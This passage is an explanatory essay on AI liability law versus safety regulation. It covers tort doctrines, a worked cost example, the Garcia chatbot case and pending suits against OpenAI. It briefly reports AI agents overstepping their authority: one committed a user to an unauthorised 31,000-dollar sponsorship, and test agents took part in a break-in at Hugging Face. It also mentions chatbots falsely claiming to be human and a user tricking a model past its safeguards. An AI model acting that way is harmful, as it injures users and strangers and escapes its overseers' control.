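# Is AI safety regulation justified when liability law rarely reaches developers?

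## The question, the legal terms and a worked example

AI safety regulation means rules, enforced by a public authority, that require AI developers to take precautions before anyone is harmed. Most proposals target frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies are already subject to general law, which applies to every business and was not written with AI in mind. For example, a person injured by a company's carelessness can sue it, and a consumer protection agency can act against a company that deceives its customers.

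The case for special safety rules depends partly on how well general law already works. A developer that reliably paid for the harm it caused would have a strong reason to prevent that harm, and further rules might add little besides cost. If developers seldom pay, a legislature can try to fix liability law, require precautions directly, or do both.

American politicians took up the choice between regulation and liability in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that the companies should "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*). Days later the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House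 committee that the best guarantee of safety was to make the creators of AI liable for it (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). By October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, while legal experts doubted that American law covers AI agents that go rogue, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The European Union has gone further with liability, and its new strict rules on defective products apply from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

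### The legal terms

USC Law Library's *Tort Law Research Guide* defines a tort as a wrong, other than a breach of contract, that a civil court can remedy. The court usually orders the wrongdoer to pay money, called damages. For example, tort law lets a cyclist sue the driver who knocked her down, even though they had no agreement with each other. The state may also prosecute the driver for a crime, but that is a separate case, and a conviction does not by itself pay her hospital bill. Each US state has its own tort law, most of it made by judges in deciding cases.

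Most tort claims for accidents rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence depends on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. Under strict liability, the person who caused the harm must pay whether or not they took care. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives examples of both. A driver who hits someone while speeding or texting is negligent. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for harm from the flying rubble or the bite, even after taking every reasonable precaution.

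Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. It overlaps with strict liability, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Suppose a new kettle has a wiring fault and gives its owner a shock. In many states she can recover from the maker by proving the fault, without showing that anyone in the factory was careless. If the kettle is sound and she pours boiling water over her own hand, the maker owes her nothing, whereas the dynamite user pays even when the dynamite works perfectly. American product liability mixes stricter and more negligence-like standards, and the mixture varies from state to state, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

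All of these are forms of ex post liability, in which payment comes after harm has happened. Ex ante regulation consists of rules that bind before any harm happens and that a public authority enforces. A speed limit is ex ante regulation, while a pedestrian's claim for a broken leg is ex post liability. The police can fine a speeding driver who has hit nobody. That fine also comes after the event, but it is a penalty for breaking the rule, so it belongs with regulation. Licensing is a stronger form of ex ante regulation, under which an activity, such as driving, may not begin or continue without official permission.

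### Liability as a price

Economists describe liability as a price on harm done to others. In an example from *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a factory's smoke does $1,000 of damage, which a $100 scrubber would prevent. The damage falls on other people, so a factory that considers only its profits will not buy the scrubber. Economists call such a cost a negative externality. If the factory has to pay for the damage, it will buy the scrubber because that costs less. The neighbours could instead offer the factory money to install one, but Shavell points out that such bargains tend to fail when there are many victims or when victims cannot know in advance who will injure them. Strangers harmed through an AI system would usually be in that position.

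Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. The level of care that is best for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for its precautions and for the harm from any accident, so its expected cost is the same sum and it chooses that level of care. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it took less than reasonable care. If the courts set the standard of reasonable care correctly, meeting it costs the company less than falling short and paying for accidents, so the company chooses the same level.

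Strict liability is attractive partly because a court needs to know so little to apply it. The court has to measure the harm, while the company, which understands its own technology, works out how to prevent it. Under negligence, the court must also judge how much care was reasonable. A regulator writing rules in advance has a similar problem.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies this reasoning to frontier AI. Training and releasing frontier models creates risks that fall largely on outsiders, and Weil wants developers to bear the cost. The usual remedy for climate change is a tax, because carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure but hard to link to a particular storm. For AI, Weil expects that the risk added by a single developer decision will be hard to measure, but that an injury, once it has happened, can often be traced to a particular system.

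When courts make a company pay for only part of the harm it causes, the company spends too little on care. It stops when another dollar of precaution would save it only a dollar in expected damages, even though that dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm. It also does too much of the risky activity. Negligence law has this second weakness even when courts enforce it perfectly, because a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains. Weil gives the example of a driver in a large car. A court will ask whether he was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil thinks courts would be just as unlikely to ask whether a developer should have trained and released a poorly understood model at all.

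Setting liability too high also does damage, because a company that expects to pay for more harm than it causes will spend too much on precautions or give up worthwhile activities. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, worries about this with AI because a model can bring large benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. Charging the developer for every harm while crediting it with only some of the benefits could keep useful capabilities off the market. Weil would address this by subsidising the benefits separately and still charging for the harm.

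### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm to other people. A precaution costing $40 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. These figures are illustrative.

Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. It is $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The developer can therefore prevent $100 million of expected harm for $40 million, and society is $60 million a year better off if it does.

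Whether the developer buys the precaution depends on the share of harm paid, which is the fraction of the expected harm it causes that it expects to pay for. A developer that expects to pay for all of it saves $100 million by spending $40 million, so it buys the precaution. A developer that expects to pay for 30% saves only $30 million, so it does not. The break-even share is 40%, where the saving equals the cost.

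| Share of harm paid | Yearly cost to the developer without the precaution | Yearly cost with it, including the $40 million | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $140 million | Buy |
| 40% | $80 million | $80 million | No difference |
| 30% | $60 million | $70 million | Do not buy |

A share of 30% could mean that the developer pays in full after three accidents in ten, or that it pays 30% of the harm every time. The two are equivalent for a company that looks only at averages. The example also assumes that the developer could pay, which is doubtful for the largest accidents, and it counts only legal payments. If an accident would also cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, the precaution would save it another $10 million a year, just enough for a developer at 30% to break even.

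The 40% figure applies under strict liability. Negligence can create a stronger incentive because, as Shavell shows, a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether. Suppose courts would treat this precaution as part of reasonable care. A developer that buys it then spends $40 million and owes nothing further, while one that skips it faces its share of the full $200 million. The break-even share falls to 20%, so a developer expecting to pay for 30% would buy the precaution after all. This result assumes that courts hold a careless developer liable for every accident, including those the precaution would not have prevented. In practice, as Weil notes, plaintiffs have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their injury. If courts could identify those injuries perfectly, the careless developer would face its share of only the $100 million that the precaution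 would have saved, and the break-even share would return to 40%.

### Gaps in the law and weak enforcement

Critics of existing law make two different complaints, often together. The first is that the law does not cover the harm, so a victim would lose even with perfect evidence and unlimited money. The second is that the law covers the harm but the developer avoids paying in full, because nobody sues, the evidence is out of reach, or the case settles for a fraction of the loss. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made both complaints at a Senate hearing in May 2023. When Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies, Marcus replied that the law had gaps and that litigation can take a decade or more. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the exchange.

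Ramakrishnan gives a clear example of a gap in liability law. A developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, and the agent defrauds a customer. The customer loses money but suffers no injury or property damage, and negligence law imposes a duty to guard against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Under current doctrine, neither the developer nor anyone else is liable in negligence. Election interference by AI is another example, because it injures no particular person in a way that a court could compensate.

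Under weak enforcement, by contrast, someone with a case may not sue. Ramakrishnan considers a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and thinks the family would probably find enough evidence of carelessness to get the case to a jury. But finding that evidence costs money and the outcome is uncertain, so the family can expect a smaller settlement and may not sue at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a victim in an even worse position, because she never learns that the criminal who stole her bank password used an AI system to do it.

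Some uncompensated harm fits neither description neatly. Weil imagines a developer that runs all the standard safety tests, but a user then tricks the model into bypassing its safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. The developer would probably owe nothing because it followed normal industry practice. A supporter of the negligence standard would say the law worked as intended, while Weil, who wants strict liability, considers this outcome the law's central defect.

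The right remedy depends on why the developer pays for so little of the harm. In the worked example, suppose victims can sue over half of the harm an accident does, and the developer ends up paying for 60% of that half, or 30% of the total. Extending the law to the other half, at the same rate of payment, would raise its share to 60%, and the developer would buy the precaution. Now suppose the law already covers all the harm, but the developer pays for only 30% of it because few victims sue. A statute making the developer liable for all harm would change nothing, because it already was.

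### The second-best argument and the main answers

Economists call a policy second best when it would be unnecessary if other institutions worked properly. AI safety regulation can be defended as such a policy. If developers paid for all the harm they caused, they would take the right precautions without special rules. But they pay for only part of it, and some of the reasons for this may be impossible to remove. A public authority may therefore be justified in ordering precautions directly, even though its rules will be imperfect.

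The last clause leaves room for disagreement, because a legislature has to compare liability with regulation, and both are flawed. In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulators know too little about the risks, and injurers sometimes avoid suit or cannot pay, so either approach can work better than the other. Using both is generally better in the model than using one alone.

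There are four main answers, and many people combine them. Sacks would rely on general law. In the example, that is a bet that developers already expect to pay for more than 40% of the harm, or that other pressures will make up the difference.

Others would reform liability law so that the share rises. Weil would do this through strict liability and larger damages awards. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues for far stronger rights for private people to sue, with safety laws added on top.

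A legislature can also add targeted duties, such as requiring the $40 million precaution regardless of what share of the harm the developer expects to pay for. Or it can require a license and forbid the developer to release the model until the precaution is in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. This comes close to licensing but doesn't require permission for every release. The draft would also override state AI laws.

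Scholars have switched between these answers as the technology changed. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan recommended building on tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026, Ramakrishnan wrote that such capabilities were emerging and that rules binding developers before harm occurs had become urgent.

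## What existing law asks of AI developers

The victim of an AI accident can sue the developer on several grounds, each requiring different proof, and lawyers usually plead many at once. In one AI suit that the National Law Review summarised, the complaint alleged defects in design, manufacture and warnings, along with negligence, deceptive business practices and public nuisance. Government agencies can also act without waiting for a victim to sue.

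### Negligence

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. A claimant must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial or emotional harm.

Judges and economists often explain reasonable care with a formula that the federal judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than *PL*, the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. By this test, a developer that skipped the precaution in the worked example would be negligent. Juries seldom have such figures, and instead hear experts disagree about what other developers do and how much the company knew.

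The claimant must then show that proper care would have prevented her injury, and that the injury was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that foreseeability is hard to apply to AI agents, because a developer cannot predict all the steps an agent might choose to reach its goal. Some scholars answer that courts need only ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test helps establish a duty of care, but thinks it does not settle how to divide the blame between developer and user.

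### Product liability

A product liability claim first requires proof that the item is a product. If software is a service instead, ordinary negligence generally applies, as the AI policy group Fathom explains. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product, although the European Union's revised directive counts it as one.

The claimant must also prove that a defect caused her injury. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's specifications, like the bad wiring in the kettle. A design defect affects every unit, like a kettle lid designed in a way that lets it fall off during pouring. Depending on the state, she can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable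 risk, and she must show that a proper warning would have prevented her injury.

Most disputes about AI concern design and warnings. Users of a model generally receive the same software, so there is rarely a faulty copy to compare with a sound one, and Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious behaviour by a model counts as a manufacturing defect. The alternative-design test also resembles negligence, since it depends on what the company could have done differently and at what cost. A claimant who persuades a court that a chatbot is a product may therefore still have to prove much of what a negligence claim would require.

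### Strict and vicarious liability

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a developer can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the developer carried on such an activity and that the harm came from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. A judge decides whether the activity qualifies, commonly by asking whether it carries a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care and whether it is out of the ordinary.

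Campaigners think frontier AI passes this test. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) compares it with blasting and storing explosives, which remain risky even with safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is ultrahazardous. Let's treat it that way* makes a similar argument about models that can hack, since their guardrails are bound to be imperfect. A court might still hesitate because very few companies train frontier models but many people use them, so the answer could depend on whether the judge treats the activity as training or use.

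Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. An employer is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. The claimant has to prove the employee's tort, the employment relationship and the tort's connection with the job. The employer is liable if a delivery driver causes a crash on the delivery route, but may not be if the driver was on a long private trip, which lawyers call a frolic. A company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's torts because it does not control how the contractor works.

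Yao applies these distinctions to AI agents. In one case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the search but not the payment. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the task and assign responsibility accordingly.

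An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be held liable. Courts would have to ask what a human in its place would have owed the victim, and Ramakrishnan sees serious difficulties with that. A narrower California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomy as a complete defence, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the claim.

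### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone is hurt. States have similar laws, some of which also let consumers sue.

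It is less clear how far these powers extend to AI agents that attack strangers. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that experts were considering both the FTC's powers and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and that existing law might not give a clear answer. The Act requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, as Stanciuc notes.

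The debate followed a July 2026 intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and some 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an advocacy group has since sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group seeks a court order against further unauthorised access, but not damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

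### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied most of these grounds to a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character Technologies, founded by two former Google engineers, runs an app where people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, fictional characters and professionals such as therapists. Megan Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at age 14. The company and its co-defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim.

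According to the complaint, Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and spent most of his time on it with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted, and he withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked one of the chatbots what it would say if he came home to it right then. It urged him to do so, and he took his own life moments later.

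The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Florida's courts follow a legal text whose examples of products include cars, water heaters and chairs. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, and rejected claims over violent video games for that reason. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its chatbots imitate human habits such as stammering. Judge Conway held that the app was a product for claims about design choices like these, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

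The distinction between the design and the messages could be hard to maintain at trial, because the alleged harm came through the messages. Judge Conway answered that the design had made the harmful conversations possible. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, places her ruling in a trend that began with lawsuits over social media addiction, in which judges look at how software functions instead of excluding all software from product liability.

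The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. Judge Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots). The company had compared chatbot output to video games, but the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas, and the company had to show that chatbot output does too. She was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, so the company could argue the point again later.

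On negligence, the judge rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over the app gave it a special duty to prevent a suicide, like the duty a hospital owes its patients. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk, and reasoned that releasing the app had created such a risk. The claim for failure to warn survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The claim under Florida's deceptive practices law survived because many of the chatbots insisted they were real people, and Sewell had allegedly believed it.

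Google also remained in the case. The plaintiff alleged that Google first built the underlying model, that it supplied computing services tailored to the start-up, and that its own researchers had found the dangers. If true, this could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly assisting the start-up's wrongdoing. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for that tort, and the conduct had been directed at Sewell, not his mother.

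Ramakrishnan reports that Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed the rulings on products and speech. Other courts may find Judge Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give claimants "false hope", though he also thought such suits might overrun the AI industry.

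### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Many legal scholars would replace negligence with a stricter rule for AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, mainly because frontier models have many uses and can do harm in many ways. A developer may release a model carelessly, let thieves copy it, publish it for anyone to modify, or lose control of it during internal work. Product liability generally depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it would miss many of these cases. One example is the Hugging Face break-in, which came out of OpenAI's own testing of agents that nobody had bought. Under negligence, a court could ask whether OpenAI had run the test with reasonable care.

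Product liability also focuses a jury on the finished product and what its consumers expect. With frontier AI, the important mistake may be in the company's procedures, and the victim may never have used the model. Negligence law covers both situations. It also lets a court weigh the benefits to outsiders, which Ramakrishnan fears strict liability would suppress.

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law has two weaknesses and proposes that courts repair them. One is the gap that leaves some people without a remedy, including the customer of a fraudulent AI sales agent and a child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot engages her in sexual conversation. Ramakrishnan would have courts borrow from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs to give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be unlawful for a person to do.

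The other weakness is the cost of proving carelessness. Under Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to a jury without showing what the developer did wrong. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow similar inferences in other accident cases, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

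These changes would bring negligence closer to the strict liability that Ramakrishnan rejects, but a developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care, which is the outcome Weil objects to. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence only in comparison with other liability rules. Ramakrishnan warns that any form of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and wants regulation too, partly for that reason.

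### The case for relying on general law

General law has an advantage over any new statute because it already applies. AI developers have always had to take reasonable care, under a rule that judges developed without chatbots in mind. The standard also rises with knowledge. If a cheap and reliable test for a dangerous capability appears next year, a developer that skips it may then be negligent, whereas a statute listing the required tests would have to be amended to include it.

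Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protected established companies and discouraged experiments. Dickinson thinks the general tools of the common law, which judges build up case by case, govern technological change better than rules written for one invention.

*The risks of AI-specific liability regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the law should treat human and machine conduct alike. Under this approach, a company would be liable for fraud, discrimination or negligence whether a person or an AI was involved. Using AI would neither excuse the company nor increase its liability. *Garcia* gives this position some support, because Judge Conway applied doctrines much older than the technology to a chatbot. AI Laws' *What the Megan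 Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from her rulings that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI harms without new doctrines.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles" to new situations (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). The recent AI hacks had prompted the hearing. Ohm named state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices as possible grounds for holding AI companies to account.

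"We do need new laws that meet this critical moment," Ohm said in the same testimony. He told Liu that leaving the matter to the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law". He urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. He also suggested letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue the agent's developer under the federal hacking statute, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

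The common law can adapt only when courts decide cases, and a company that fears an unfavourable precedent has good reason to settle first. *Garcia* could have led to an appeal ruling on whether chatbot output is speech, but the parties settled. Courts may eventually extend negligence as Ramakrishnan proposes, but until they do, a developer deciding how much to spend on safety has little reason to budget for claims that no court has recognised.

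## How often harm from AI leads to payment

Even when the law favors the victim, a developer pays only if someone traces the harm to its system, a victim makes a claim, and the claim recovers some of the loss. Suppose victims notice and trace 80% of the harm, make claims over 75% of that, and recover half the loss in those claims. The developer then pays for 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30% of the harm, which is below the 40% break-even share in the worked example under strict liability.

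The same arithmetic helps compare reforms. If every traced harm led to a claim, the share would rise to exactly 40%. Raising recoveries from half the loss to two thirds would have the same effect. Tracing every harm would raise the share only to 37.5%, and the developer would still skip the precaution.

These fractions have to be shares of the total harm, not of the number of victims. Suppose an AI system injures a hundred people, one of whom loses $10 million while the other 99 lose $10,000 each. If only the first person sues, 1% of the victims have made a claim, but that claim covers 91% of the harm. The last fraction can exceed 100%, because juries sometimes award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer, on top of compensation for the victim.

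Nobody has reliable figures for these fractions when AI causes the harm. The available evidence comes from the lawsuits so far and from studies of other kinds of injury.

### The record to December 2026

Most of the cases over physical or psychological harm from AI concern chatbots.

| Action | Begun | Stage in early December 2026 | Reported verdict or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* and four related cases against Character Technologies and Google | October 2024 (*Garcia*) | Settled in January 2026 | Terms not public |
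| *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated California cases | August 2025 (*Raine*) | Pending before one judge | None |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting cases against OpenAI | April 2026 | Pending | None |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | June 2026 | Pending | None |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | Summer 2026 | Gathering evidence | None |
| Eight state suits against OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | Newly filed | None |

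Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". Their suit was the first of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined *Raine* and eleven similar cases into a single proceeding, No. 5431, so that one judge could handle their shared questions. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until the courts assigned a permanent judge. In their petition, the lawyers seeking coordination argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent on it, citing its memory for intimate details, imitation of empathy and readiness to agree.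 They also say that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing or warnings.

The proceeding included about two dozen suits in July, when the claimants' lawyers told the judge that the total could soon reach 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, that its chatbot is a service, not a product.

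Some of the newer claimants survived. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT brought on psychosis, and both are recovering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that represents them.

Other claims involve attacks by ChatGPT users. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The same month, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the police, according to Michigan Public (2026). Claimants who sued in September say that public relations officials overrode safety staff who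 wanted to alert the authorities, but OpenAI disputes this account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

In all these cases, a stored conversation connected the harm to a particular chatbot. Victims of AI-assisted fraud usually have no such record.

AI developers have paid far more over copyright. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm also representing the Tumbler Ridge families, lists the recovery among its cases. Payment was easier to obtain in this case because the pirate libraries' catalogues showed which books the company had taken, and a class action covered hundreds of thousands of them at once. Copyright law also sets a minimum award for each registered work, so the authors did not have to prove what they had lost. General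 law can therefore make a frontier developer pay a large sum, but victims of most AI accidents have none of these advantages.

### Government suits and investigations

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on one day in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, particularly to parents, when they were harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

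The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would resemble licensing, except that a judge would impose it on one company under a consumer protection law. OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

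Public enforcement can make up for some of the lawsuits that victims never file. An attorney general can act for thousands of people at once, including people who do not know they were harmed. A civil penalty may go to the state rather than to the victims, but it still raises the developer's expected cost.

The Federal Trade Commission is at an earlier stage and is still collecting evidence. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency can close an inquiry without accusing anyone.

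### Limits of the record

The lack of verdicts is weak evidence that liability has failed. By early December 2026, *Raine* had been pending for only 15 months, and the court had paused it for part of that time. Even a legal system that eventually made developers pay in full would have produced few judgments so soon.

Confidentiality hides the size of the payments made. ABC 17 News reported that the terms of Character Technologies and Google's settlement with the families were "not immediately available". The families may have received a small fraction of their losses or more than a jury would have awarded. Claims settled before anyone files a suit usually leave no public trace.

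The number of people harmed is also unknown. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was more than a million people a week. Some of these conversations may have helped the user, and the estimate doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Without that number, nobody can calculate a claiming rate from the 33 suits.

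The cases also cover a narrow range of harm. Most concern what a chatbot told one user, and none involves losses close to those of the $10 billion accident in the worked example. A developer might pay for a large share of the harm chatbots do to individual users but very little of the harm from an accident that size.

### How many injured people claim

Research on other injuries suggests that most victims never make a liability claim. The standard American survey is *Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* (1991), by Deborah Hensler and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute. They surveyed about 26,000 households and asked people hurt in accidents how they had tried to recover their losses. About 10% of those injured tried to get money from someone who might have been at fault, and about 2% sued.

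How often people claimed depended heavily on the type of accident. They claimed for about 44% of injuries in motor accidents, but for only about 3% of injuries that happened away from both roads and workplaces. After a car crash, the victim generally knows who hit her, and the driver usually has insurance.

RAND's figures do not show how many valid claims went unmade, because many accidents are nobody else's fault. Someone who falls off their own ladder may have no one to sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study came closer to measuring unmade claims. Doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984 and judged which injuries had resulted from negligence. Localio and colleagues (1991) then matched the records with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of the negligent injuries had led to a claim. A similar study of Utah and Colorado by Studdert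 and colleagues (2000) found that 97% of patients injured by negligence had not sued.

For most claims in the New York sample, reviewers had found no negligent injury in the patient's records. Some careful doctors were sued, even though most careless treatment led to no claim.

Claimants with good cases did much better. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed malpractice claims and found that 73% of those involving an injury caused by error ended in payment. In medicine, at least, potential liability is avoided much more often because injured people don't claim than because their claims fail. Combining this payment rate with the New York claiming rate suggests that fewer than 1.5% of negligent injuries led to payment. The share of harm compensated would be higher, because people with severe injuries are more likely to claim.

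Some harm from AI resembles medical injury more closely than others. A patient often cannot tell whether bad treatment or the illness made her worse, and a fraud victim often cannot tell whether an AI system helped the criminal. But a parent who finds a long conversation about suicide with a chatbot on a child's phone has evidence that few patients have. The claiming rate for chatbot deaths could therefore be well above 2%, while the rate for AI-assisted fraud might be below it.

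### Meta's settlement and the Tesla verdict

The states' case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives some idea of how long the suits against OpenAI may take. State attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021. In October 2023, 42 of them sued, accusing Meta of designing its products to addict children. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge mostly rejected Meta's attempt to end the case and scheduled a trial for August 2026 with an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge.

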